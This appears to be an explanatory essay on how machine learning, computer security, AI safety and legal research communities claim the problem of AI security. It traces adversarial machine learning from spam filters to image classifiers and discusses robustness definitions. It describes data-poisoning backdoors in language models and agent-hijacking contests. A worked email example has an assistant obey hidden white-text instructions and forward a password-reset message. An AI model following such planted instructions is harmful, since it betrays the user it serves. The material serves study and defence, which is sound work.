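# Which Disciplines Take Responsibility for the Security of AI Systems

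## The research communities and the idea of owning a problem

AI security is the protection of AI systems against deliberate attack. These systems range from spam filters and image classifiers to assistants built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. Attackers break ordinary software mostly through mistakes in code or configuration. Learning systems also have another weakness, because a training procedure derives their rules from examples. An attacker who can plant examples, or find inputs unlike any in the training data, may change the system's behaviour without touching its code.

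Several groups of researchers study these attacks and the defences against them. Most belong to machine learning or computer security. A newer group calls its field AI safety, and smaller numbers of lawyers and social scientists also take part. These groups disagree even about when the work began. No group is undisputedly in charge of the subject, and a group can claim part of it, such as the right to say what counts as a solution, without taking on the rest.

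### What attackers do

Most of the research concerns four kinds of attack. One is evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign, and the camera system of an older Tesla misread the sign and took the car 50 miles an hour over the limit. The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose to cause an error.

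Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. In 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of several sizes on text to which they had added 250 doctored documents. Every model acquired a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, and produced gibberish when the phrase appeared. For the largest model, the documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers did not establish whether such a backdoor survives the further training companies give a model before release.

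Extraction attacks copy a model, or recover the data used to train it, by querying the model and recording its answers. For example, if a bank sells access to a model that scores loan applications, a competitor can submit thousands of invented applications, record the scores and train its own model on the pairs. The copy saves the competitor money, but it can also help someone attack the original. Papernot (2018) explained in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that different models tend to make similar mistakes, so an attacker can search the copy at leisure for inputs that fool it and then use them against the original.

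Prompt injection works because language models receive their instructions and the material they read as one stream of text. If a web page contains an instruction to recommend a particular hotel, for example, the model may follow it as though the user had typed it. An attack can do more harm when the model is an agent, which can send messages, run code or buy things as well as write.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, catalogued these attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that writes technical standards. They sort attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. According to a summary by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the headings for models that predict are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, with prompt injection, supply-chain attacks, misuse and the security of agents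 added for models that generate text or images. Extraction comes under privacy. NIST offers the catalogue as guidance towards standard terms for the machine learning and cybersecurity communities, which suggests the two don't yet share a vocabulary.

### Who studies the attacks

In machine learning, a good result is usually a higher score on a shared test, averaged over examples that researchers hold back from training. This practice assumes that the data a model receives in use will follow the same statistical distribution as its training data, an assumption Papernot put at the centre of the subject. It holds well enough for translation or the game of Go. Papernot's counter-example is an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. The model must still assign one of these categories to someone who is merely short-sighted, because nothing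 in its design checks whether an input belongs in any of them, and attackers look for such inputs.

Machine learning researchers who study adversarial examples publish mainly at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They test against bad cases, commonly by capping how far an attacker may alter an image and then reporting the share of test images that the model still labels correctly. That headline figure is still an average over the test set.

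Computer security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and ask whether the system holds against anyone who fits it. They prize a working attack on a system people rely on, or a defence that survives attackers who know how it works. They do not expect perfection. Papernot, following the computer scientist Butler Lampson, compared computer security with the locks on a house: someone can always break in, and the aim is to make breaking in harder until the cost of protection balances the cost of recovering from a burglary. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, in their classic 1975 list of security design principles, called the effort an attack requires the work factor. Papernot remarked that by 2018 most research on attacks against machine learning had stopped taking it into account, probably because researchers had turned to images,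 which anyone can alter instantly and at will.

The security community publishes at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security and the ACM's CCS conference. It has its own form of review article, the systematization of knowledge (SoK). *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) lists SoK papers on machine learning from 2018 onwards, on subjects ranging from speech recognition to the leakage of training data.

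AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether or not an attacker is involved, and people still disagree about where their subject ends and security begins. A good result may be evidence that a model behaves dangerously in some circumstance, or a method for supervising a model that outperforms people. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a study of where social workers fit among the technology professions, calls this the newest of the research communities around AI and observes that its work circulates largely as preprints (papers posted before journal review) from industry laboratories. It also takes the succession of names, from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety, as a sign that no settled discipline exists yet, but this is weak evidence because the names refer to partly different groups of people.

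Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the safety community in 2024. They observed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and described close-knit networks with a shared jargon and roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses their account to raise a worry about the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes requiring researchers to document and share their materials. The worry is about standards of evidence, since a forum post can shape opinion among safety researchers without the sort of review a security conference would demand.

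Legal scholars and social scientists ask who bears the harm when a system fails, who could have prevented it, and what rule or institution would make them do so. They publish in law reviews, in social science journals and at the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) explained why their conclusions had so little influence on engineers. AI development lacked the standards of liability that other expert professions accept, and its subfields differed among themselves, which made it hard to say who counted as an expert or who should answer for a failure. Lawyers and philosophers could not enforce standards that had no established body of expertise behind them and were hard to translate from technical and mathematical language into terms outsiders could use.

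The communities also have different sources of funding, though these overlap considerably. Technology companies pay for much of machine learning research, through their own laboratories and grants to universities. Academic security research relies more on governments, and in the United States both the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA have funded work on attacks against learning systems. AI safety developed with philanthropic funding, above all from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), and now also receives money from AI companies and government institutes. University salaries and foundation grants support most of the legal and social research. Researchers often work across these communities. Papernot, for example, worked at Google Brain, a machine learning laboratory, and gave the 2018 talk at a workshop attached to a security conference.

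### Ownership, jurisdiction and boundary work

The idea of owning a problem comes from sociology. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), Joseph Gusfield asked why Americans talked about drink-driving as they did. A fatal crash has many causes, including the driver's drinking, the design of the car, the state of the road and the lack of any other way home from the bar, but public discussion focused on the driver. For Gusfield, a group owns a problem when other people accept its account of what the problem is. He distinguished ownership from causal responsibility, which concerns what caused the harm, and from political responsibility, which is the obligation to do something about it. Different parties can hold each of these, and some would rather hold none, such as a car maker that benefits when the public blames drivers for crashes.

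Andrew Abbott, a sociologist of medicine, law and other professions, used the word "jurisdiction" for the link between a profession and its work. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, quotes him on how expert knowledge enables a profession to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it". Professions press their claims to jurisdiction before the public, the law and one another. Sometimes one profession wins exclusive control, sometimes one accepts a subordinate place, and sometimes two split the work by type of client or task.

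One way for a field to win ownership of a problem is to redescribe it so that it falls within that field. Abbott called this strategy abstraction, and *A Disputed Hegemony* traces it in the history of Dutch neurosurgery. Research on AI attacks offers another example. Introducing its experiments on agents that follow planted instructions, NIST describes agent hijacking as "the latest incarnation of an age-old computer security problem". On that description, security engineers are the people to consult, and they already know many of the remedies. If the same event is described as a model's failure to identify whose instructions it should follow, it becomes a training problem, which machine learning and AI safety researchers regard as theirs.

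Abbott's theory fits research communities imperfectly. Doctors and lawyers apply knowledge to individual cases. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* applies the theory to the study of publication and citation counts, and describes the full sequence in an established profession as diagnosis, inference and treatment. A research paper can stop before treatment. Someone who publishes a new attack has classified a problem, reasoned about it and earned a reputation by doing so, while leaving the fix to whoever runs the system.

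Groups stake such claims through boundary work, a term that Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, applied to scientists who pick out certain features of science to set it apart from something else. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, presented science as empirical and useful when the rival was the Church, and as abstract and pure when the rival was engineering. Gieryn found that professions argue this way to expand into territory that others claim, to shut out rivals as amateurs or frauds, and to protect their independence by placing blame elsewhere.

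The part of Gieryn's study most relevant to security is about blame. His example is a 1982 report in which a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences considered how American technology was reaching the Soviet military. The panel set basic university research apart and attributed the leaks to equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. When it discussed funding in the same report, it presented basic research as the foundation of American technology. Science is both pure and applied, so both descriptions were true, and the panel used whichever suited its purpose. Gieryn did not call this bad faith. He studied the border between science and everything else, and only suggested in closing that disciplines within science argue the same way. Applying his study to machine learning and computer security therefore goes beyond the cases he examined.

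These accounts help separate three things that "owning a problem" can mean. A group may have the authority to define the problem, so that its terms and tests determine what counts as an attack or a defence. It may receive the credit, such as publications, jobs and grants. And it may be responsible for fixing things, so that others can fairly blame it when a system fails. In an operating theatre, surgeons hold most of the authority, credit and responsibility. In AI security, these may be split between groups. Machine learning researchers may set the benchmark, a security researcher may win a prize for breaking the defence that topped it, and an engineer at a bank who has met none of them may have to keep the product running.

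### An email with a hidden instruction

An email assistant might be able to search a user's mailbox, summarise messages and send replies. A stranger could send the user a message with an instruction hidden in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to find the latest password-reset message and forward it to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant combines the request and the text of the new messages into a single input. The model has no dependable way to tell them apart, so it may carry out the stranger's instruction as well as the user's.

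A machine learning researcher would collect several thousand messages of this kind, run the assistant on them and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. The researcher would then change the model itself by training it further on examples where the right response is to ignore the planted line, and check that the assistant still summarises ordinary mail as well as before.

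A security researcher would first describe the attacker, who can send the user any number of emails and has read the paper that explains the defence. The researcher would then ask whether any message gets through and what the attacker gains. They would probably leave the model alone and restrict what it can do. Under the principle of least privilege, a component gets only the permissions its task needs, and summarising mail doesn't require permission to send it. If users insist on replies, a check outside the model can hold any message to an unfamiliar address until the user approves it. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. These restrictions are less convenient for the user, but they keep the password-reset message in the mailbox even if the model is tricked as often as before.

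An AI safety researcher sees the email as one instance of a wider question about whose instructions a model follows. The researcher also asks whether the model tells the user what it found, and whether it would do something worse if it had wider powers. A fix might be to train the model in which sources to obey, or to add a second model that watches the assistant's actions and stops suspicious ones. The case is hard to classify as only a safety problem or only a security problem. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) classes prompt injection as a security breach that can harm users, but it also counts a model's excessive trust in its input as a safety flaw that lets the attack in.

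A lawyer would ask who pays for the damage. The stranger has probably broken the law and is probably out of reach, the provider may have disclaimed liability, and the user asked only for a summary. The lawyer would look to change a contract, a duty to report incidents or a default setting. A social scientist might interview users about whether they knew that an unread message could trigger an action. All of these people could publish on the case, but only the company that sells the assistant can change the product.

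Their measurements can also point in opposite directions. Suppose retraining brings the attack success rate down from 30% to 1%. On a benchmark that is a large advance. Now let one attacker send 200 messages. Each fails with probability 0.99, all 200 fail with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, and so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

The attacker's chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th message. To keep that chance below 5% over 200 tries, the defender would have to reduce the success rate per message to roughly 0.026%, or about one in 3,900. How serious an 87% chance is depends on the work factor, the effort and resources an attack requires. Sending 200 emails takes almost no effort or money, whereas taping over 200 road signs would take days and probably attract the police.

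The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, each with the same 1% chance of success. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts, while variation between targets lowers their chances. For example, if 2% of malicious messages work on half of all users' assistants and none work on the other half, the average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 200 tries works against a randomly chosen user is only 49%.

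In NIST's own experiments on agents, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80% when testers repeated their attacks, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine learning developers. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached 82% by the second attempt and more than 98% by the fifth, so they were not independent. Most likely the attacks failed repeatedly on some tasks and succeeded early on others. A test that stopped at one attempt would still have understated the success rate by 23 percentage points.

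In a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reports 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks. NIST helped analyse the data. The attack success rates Gray Swan published were much lower for some models than for others, but every model was hijacked at least once.

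## The historical record from spam filters to image classifiers

Research on attacks against learning systems took shape around 2004, and its first subject was email. Many spam filters of the time used naive Bayes, a method that learns from labelled messages how strongly each word points to spam. In a simple version, the filter gives each word the weight

w = ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)],

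adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Suppose "pills" appears in 5% of spam and 0.05% of legitimate mail, while "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Their weights are about +4.6 and −2.3, so two words like "meeting" cancel out "pills". Researchers call such a filter linear, because each word adds the same amount to the total whatever else the message contains. A spammer can leave the sales pitch as it is and add innocent words until the total falls below the threshold.

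### Good words

Spammers were already evading filters when academics took up the problem. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how to use one learning filter to find the words that would get spam past another. Later that year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), computer scientists at the University of Washington, described the contest between spammers and filters mathematically in *Adversarial Classification*. They presented the work at KDD, a data mining conference.

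Dalvi and colleagues described filtering as a game. In their simplest version, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost one for each word added, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. They tested it on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, but it missed all 481 after the simulated spammer added words. They then built a filter that allowed for the spammer's best move by estimating how likely it was that a message had started out as more obvious spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

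The result depended on each side knowing the other's costs and methods, which Dalvi and colleagues conceded was unlikely in practice. They also ran the game for many rounds, and it never settled. Words the spammer used in one round looked suspicious in the next, the spammer then dropped them, and they began to look innocent again.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much a spammer could do with less knowledge. Daniel Lowd was also at the University of Washington, and Christopher Meek was at Microsoft Research. They trained filters on 500,000 messages that users of Microsoft's Hotmail had labelled, and presented the results at CEAS, a conference on email and spam. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers had been adding them to their mail for some time. Words that were common in news reports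 or online discussions but rare in spam worked far better. Adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30.

Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with another linear method, maximum entropy, which missed 31% less spam at the same rate of false alarms but gave some words very large negative weights. They scaled the weights so that a total of −1 would get the median blocked message through the filter. The largest negative weight in the maximum entropy filter was −0.63, so a single word could provide almost two thirds of the total needed. In the naive Bayes filter it was −0.13, so a spammer needed at least eight words. Comparing the filters on accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. Lowd and Meek suggested frequent retraining as a remedy, which worked well in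 early tests.

People who built filters were following the research. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, a 2006 article in the anti-malware trade publication Virus Bulletin, reviewed Lowd and Meek's findings and an experiment in which tampered training mail made a filter more likely to block legitimate messages.

### Workshops and a shared vocabulary

The first general account of the subject came from the University of California, Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), published at an ACM security symposium, covered any system that learns, not just spam filters. It classified attacks in three ways. The first was whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only with inputs to the finished system. The second was whether the attacker wants to get harmful items through or to cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. The third was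 whether the attack has a particular target. Adding good words to spam, for example, leaves the training data alone and lets harmful items through.

Members of the Berkeley group then demonstrated a different kind of attack on SpamBayes, a widely used filter. An attacker who controlled 1% of the filter's training messages could fill them with dictionary words, so that the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked real mail. In 2010 Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published a fuller version of the taxonomy, illustrated with attacks on SpamBayes, this time in the journal *Machine Learning*.

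Machine learning venues had been open to security work for some years. Chan and Lippmann (2006) edited a special topic on computer security for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and could point to workshops in 2003 and 2004. Most of that work used learning to catch attackers. In 2007 Richard Lippmann and Pavel Laskov organised a workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS) on attackers who manipulate the learning itself. The stated purposes of *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* included starting a dialogue between security and machine learning researchers who were already working on such problems, and drawing the NIPS community's attention to computer security.

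The security conference CCS hosted the first AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, in 2008, and the workshop became annual. Huang and colleagues, again from the Berkeley group, published "Adversarial Machine Learning" there in 2011. The main security conferences took less interest in attacks on machine learning. Jiang, Nagra and Ahammad (2016), in *SoK*, surveyed roughly 120 papers from 2008 onwards that applied machine learning to security, nearly all from leading security conferences and KDD. Only two assumed an attacker who would try to mislead the learner as well as evade it. The survey covered defensive uses of machine learning, so it will have missed some papers about attacks. Still, most security researchers who used machine learning in those years seem to have trusted it to behave as it did in the laboratory.

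In slides for SysSec (2011), a European network of security researchers, Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin described a "security community" and a "learning community" and called for interdisciplinary research in both. Two events brought the communities closer the following year. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Laskov published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) at the machine learning conference ICML. In September, researchers met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The organisers of the seminar, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012), were Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar of Berkeley, Laskov of Tübingen, and Fabio Roli of Cagliari.

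The programme's 22 invited talks ranged from game theory to digital forensics. In the manifesto that followed in 2013, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues called for methods with provable security guarantees and listed applications outside traditional computer security where similar problems might arise. The list included computer vision, but mainly for biometrics, such as face and fingerprint recognition. They did not single out the recognition of everyday objects in photographs, which soon became the standard problem.

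### Two attacks in 2013

Some researchers still hoped that nonlinear classifiers, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others, would be harder to fool. Nedim Šrndić and Laskov had reported evidence for this early in 2013. They built a detector for malicious PDF files using a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files when the SVM was nonlinear, but the attack was better suited to linear classifiers.

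Both men then joined Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, who designed an attack for nonlinear classifiers and presented it at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. A classifier of this sort computes a score g(x) for a file x, and calls the file malicious if the score is above zero. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

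minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the file has changed and d_max is the most the attacker can afford. The gradient of g tells the attacker how the score responds to a small change in each feature. The attacker makes the change that lowers the score fastest, recomputes the gradient and repeats, returning to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step goes outside it.

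In the main experiment, the features were counts of keywords in a PDF file's internal structure. Removing keywords could break the file, so the attacker could only add them, for instance by inserting comments. Five to ten additions almost always got malware past a linear SVM. The nonlinear SVM required somewhat more. Neural networks with one hidden layer were harder to evade at first, because the score was almost flat for many malicious files and the gradient gave no useful direction. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that moved the file towards regions full of legitimate files, which gave the attack a way to lower the score.

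Another experiment tested an attacker who could not see inside the detector. This attacker queried the detector to label 100 files from outside its training set, trained a substitute on them, and then attacked the substitute. The resulting files got past the real detector almost as often as those made by an attacker who could see inside it.

In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posted a result that drew far more attention. The authors worked at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, and they presented the paper the next year at ICLR, then a new conference devoted to deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). They wanted to understand what such networks learn. Half the paper is about whether individual units in a network stand for recognisable things. The other half describes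 a search for the smallest change r to an image x that makes a network f give a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in its valid range.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs of various objects so that AlexNet, the network that had transformed image recognition the year before, classified them as "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, or less than two steps out of 255. People could not see the difference. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered images adversarial examples, although their paper does not describe an attacker.

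They then tested whether images altered to fool one network would fool another. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Images altered just enough to fool the first network every time had only a weak effect on the second, raising its error rate from 2.1% to 5.9%. Larger alterations raised it to 43%, while random noise of the same size produced an error rate of only 2.7%. Networks with different numbers of layers also made some of the same mistakes.

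| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | September 2013, ECML PKDD | December 2013 preprint; ICLR 2014 |
| Data | PDF files; handwritten digits | Photographs; handwritten digits |
| Models | SVMs; networks with one hidden layer | Deep networks; also some linear classifiers |
| Object of the search | Most confident error within a fixed budget of changes | Smallest change that causes a chosen error |
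| Attacker | Malware author who must keep the file working | None |
| Transfer | Substitute of the same type, trained on other files | Networks of other designs, or with other training data |

After 2014 the typical study used photographs or images of digits and assumed an attacker who could adjust every pixel slightly. The data were public and already labelled, and anyone with a trained network could run the attack, whereas malware researchers needed a collection of malicious files and had to take some care to keep them working. The later attacks also began with a harmless image. The survey *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that Lowd and Meek had begun with something malicious and disguised it, and that a disguise which spoiled the sales message was of little use to the spammer. In the image studies, the allowed size of a change depended on whether a person would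 see it, and researchers usually expressed this as a mathematical distance between images.

### Biggio and Roli's claim to priority

By 2017, newcomers commonly dated adversarial machine learning from Szegedy and colleagues. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) set out to correct them, tracing the subject to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and citing the workshops as evidence of an established field. They argued that work on deep networks had been independently rediscovering things that researchers in this field already knew.

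They are plainly right about the date. A field with a taxonomy, an annual workshop and papers at ICML had existed for years. But their choice of 2004 is debatable. They themselves mention earlier experiments with fake fingerprints that fooled biometric scanners. In learning theory, Michael Kearns and Ming Li published an analysis of learning from maliciously corrupted examples in 1993, and Li and colleagues trace the idea of planning for the worst case back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions. Spam in 2004 is a reasonable starting point for sustained research on attacks against working classifiers, a narrower subject than learning with an opponent.

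The charge of rediscovery fits some results better than others. One of Biggio and Roli's examples is an attack that repeatedly takes a gradient step and then returns to the permitted region. This later became a standard way to test image classifiers, and the 2013 paper sets it out line by line. That paper also describes using a substitute model when the attacker can't see the target. Biggio and Roli also compare adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked examples, to the work of Dalvi and colleagues, but the resemblance is looser. The 2004 filter calculated how a spammer would have altered each message, and its main results did not come from retraining on attacked mail. Biggio and colleagues suggested in 2013 that developers could add attack samples to the training data, but it was Szegedy and colleagues who tried this on a neural network. They reduced its error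 rate on ordinary test digits to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using a standard technique for preventing overfitting.

One detail of the priority claim is wrong. Biggio and Roli write that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits "against nonlinear learning algorithms", but the digit experiment, which turned a 3 into a 7, used a linear SVM. The 2013 paper states this, as does *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library that includes the same demonstration. The nonlinear results were on PDF files, and *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits that attack with first showing that nonlinear malware detectors were vulnerable. The error does not affect the general argument, but it matters for deciding who first fooled a neural network with an image.

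Szegedy and colleagues' paper showed that a deep network with excellent results on photographs would fail after a change too small to see, which earlier research on attacking classifiers had not shown. It was also the first to show that attacks could transfer between networks of different designs. The vulnerability of linear classifiers was already known. Biggio and colleagues had attacked small neural networks by following the gradient, and had shown that an attack could transfer to a model trained on different data.

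The changes were tiny partly because of the data. On digits, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average change of about 0.06 to fool networks with two hidden layers, roughly nine times the change they needed for photographs. In their digit experiment, Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change equal to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The two papers measured change differently, so these figures don't show which attack was subtler on digits. The invisible changes that made the 2014 result famous came from larger images and deeper networks, which Biggio and colleagues had not tried.

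Biggio and Roli call the two findings a "parallel discovery" from different premises, and cite a talk by Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, for the same account. Szegedy's group had expected that changing a network's answer would require visible changes to the object or its background, and were surprised that tiny changes were enough. Their paper's 13 references include no earlier work on attacks against learning systems, which fits this account. The two papers became public about three months apart, though Biggio and Roli's timeline puts them in 2013 and 2014 because it goes by publication at a reviewed venue.

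Deep learning researchers do not seem to have answered the priority claim in print. The closest thing to a reply is *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which predates the claim. The paper begins its account of related work with Szegedy and colleagues, but it also remarks that people had often taken adversarial examples for a flaw of deep networks, "even though linear classifiers have the same problem", which is close to what the spam researchers had found. Goodfellow later gave Biggio and Roli comments on their timeline, so the two sides were at least in contact about the dates.

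*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of adversarial examples, while *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), which Biggio and Roli co-wrote, says that Biggio's work anticipated it. Both can be correct, depending on the definition of an adversarial example. The credit belongs to Szegedy and colleagues if the example must look identical to the original, but if the term covers any input that someone has altered to cause an error, spammers were producing adversarial examples before 2004.

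### What venues, dates and citations show about ownership

Choosing between those definitions also affects whose standards apply. Biggio and Roli used their history to argue that a security test should let attackers make the most damaging change available to them, and that testers learn much less from the smallest change that causes an error. This is boundary work of the kind Gieryn described, since researchers whose field began with defending against spammers and malware authors have reason to demand a realistic attacker. Others went further and questioned whether research on tiny perturbations is security research at all.

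The venues give little support to the idea that security researchers led work on the subject until machine learning researchers took over. Dalvi and colleagues published at a data mining conference, and two of the most important attacks by Biggio and his collaborators appeared at machine learning conferences. The Berkeley group published its taxonomy first at a security symposium and later in a machine learning journal. A venue shows which reviewers accepted a paper and which audience the researchers hoped to reach, but it is poor evidence of their own discipline, especially when the same people publish in both fields.

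Many of the pioneers worked in both security and machine learning. Laskov helped to organise the NIPS workshop, built malware detectors and co-wrote the ICML paper on poisoning. Nelson worked with the Berkeley group and then with Laskov and Biggio in Europe. The overlap continued after deep learning researchers arrived. Goodfellow worked with Papernot and others on a paper about attacking models through queries, which appeared at a security conference in 2017. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke defences for neural networks in papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and at AISec, and they did so again with Anish Athalye in a 2018 ICML paper.

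Citations are better evidence of which discipline had the authority to define the problem. After 2014, many researchers took their definition of an adversarial example from Szegedy and colleagues, and by 2018 Li and colleagues described the insistence on imperceptible changes as a restriction that the deep learning community had added. That community also received credit for starting the field, and security researchers helped give it that credit. Biggio and Roli list eleven recent papers that implicitly accept the wrong starting date, and they class eight as computer security and three as computer vision.

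These records contain little about who was responsible for repairs. Lowd and Meek could recommend retraining a filter more often, but whoever ran the mail service had to do it, and such work seldom leads to a publication. Calls for dialogue also continued. The *Call for Papers* for a later workshop on machine learning and security again proposed bringing the two communities together, as did Biggio, Carlini and colleagues at Dagstuhl in 2022. Two of the Dagstuhl seminar's four leaders were Laskov, who had organised the NIPS workshop fifteen years earlier, and Rieck.

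## Arguments about how to define robustness, safety and security

Researchers who attack and defend learning systems disagree about how to define robustness, safety and security. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs change. After 2014 most papers measured it by making small changes to images, but by 2018 some machine learning researchers doubted that this had much to do with security. Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between AI safety and AI security. The usual distinction is that safety deals with accidents and security deals with attacks, but this gives odd results in some ordinary cases.

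### Expected loss and robust loss

Training normally aims for a low expected loss:

E[L(f(x), y)].

Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is the correct label, and f(x) is the model's answer. The loss L is a penalty for a bad answer. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. E stands for the average over the inputs the model is likely to receive and their correct labels. Researchers estimate this average from test examples. When the loss is always 0 or 1, the expected loss is the error rate.

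Research on adversarial examples uses the robust loss instead:

E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)].

Here δ is a change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size allowed. For images, size is often the largest change to any one pixel. For each input, "max" gives the highest loss that an allowed change can cause, and E averages these losses over all inputs. The robust loss can't be lower than the expected loss, because making no change is always allowed.

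*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports error rates on unaltered and attacked photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. An ordinary network got 7% of the unaltered photographs wrong, but 98% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. Adversarial training reduced errors on attacked photographs to 48% but raised errors on unaltered ones to 17%.

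The true robust losses may be higher than measured, because the attack searches for the worst change and can miss it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that measuring robustness exactly is in general NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it. When they wrote, stronger attacks had already shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

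The robust loss has no term for the attacker's goal or the effort an attack takes. If every wrong answer counts the same, mistaking one breed of dog for another is as bad as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A change that takes a specialist a week also counts the same as one that takes a second. The attacker can't choose the original input x, must keep the change within ε, and can succeed only by altering the input.

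### Whether small changes are a security problem

Gilmer and colleagues, four of them at Google Brain and one at Princeton, based their argument on these omissions. They started from the premise, which few security researchers would dispute, that a paper claiming to improve security should describe a plausible attacker. They found that more than fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn example and may alter it by at most ε. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and did not find one.

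Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture or footage filmed from a television screen. A spammer has to get an advertisement across but can design the image from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its face-recognition camera.

Gilmer and colleagues also examined the examples that other papers used as motivation. A common one was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car would misread it. An attacker who wants a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway because the wind blows them over. Another example was a licence plate altered so that traffic cameras would misread it. Drivers can already buy a clear spray meant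 to overexpose any photograph of the plate, which would also prevent a human reviewer from reading it.

Subtlety sometimes helps attackers, who may be able to deny what they did or use the same trick for longer. Gilmer and colleagues accepted this but replied that subtlety is only a preference. An attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change will try a visible one, so a defence that works only against invisible changes won't stop them.

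They tested this on the best available defence for handwritten digits, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues had published in 2017. Nobody had broken it under the usual rules. The defence failed completely when the attacker could change the background of each image without limit, as long as the digit stayed readable. A cruder attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to find an error and used no information about the model's design or training.

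A defence can even make the simplest attack easier. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. This would take about 14 tries on average against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which has a 7% error rate, but about six against the adversarially trained network.

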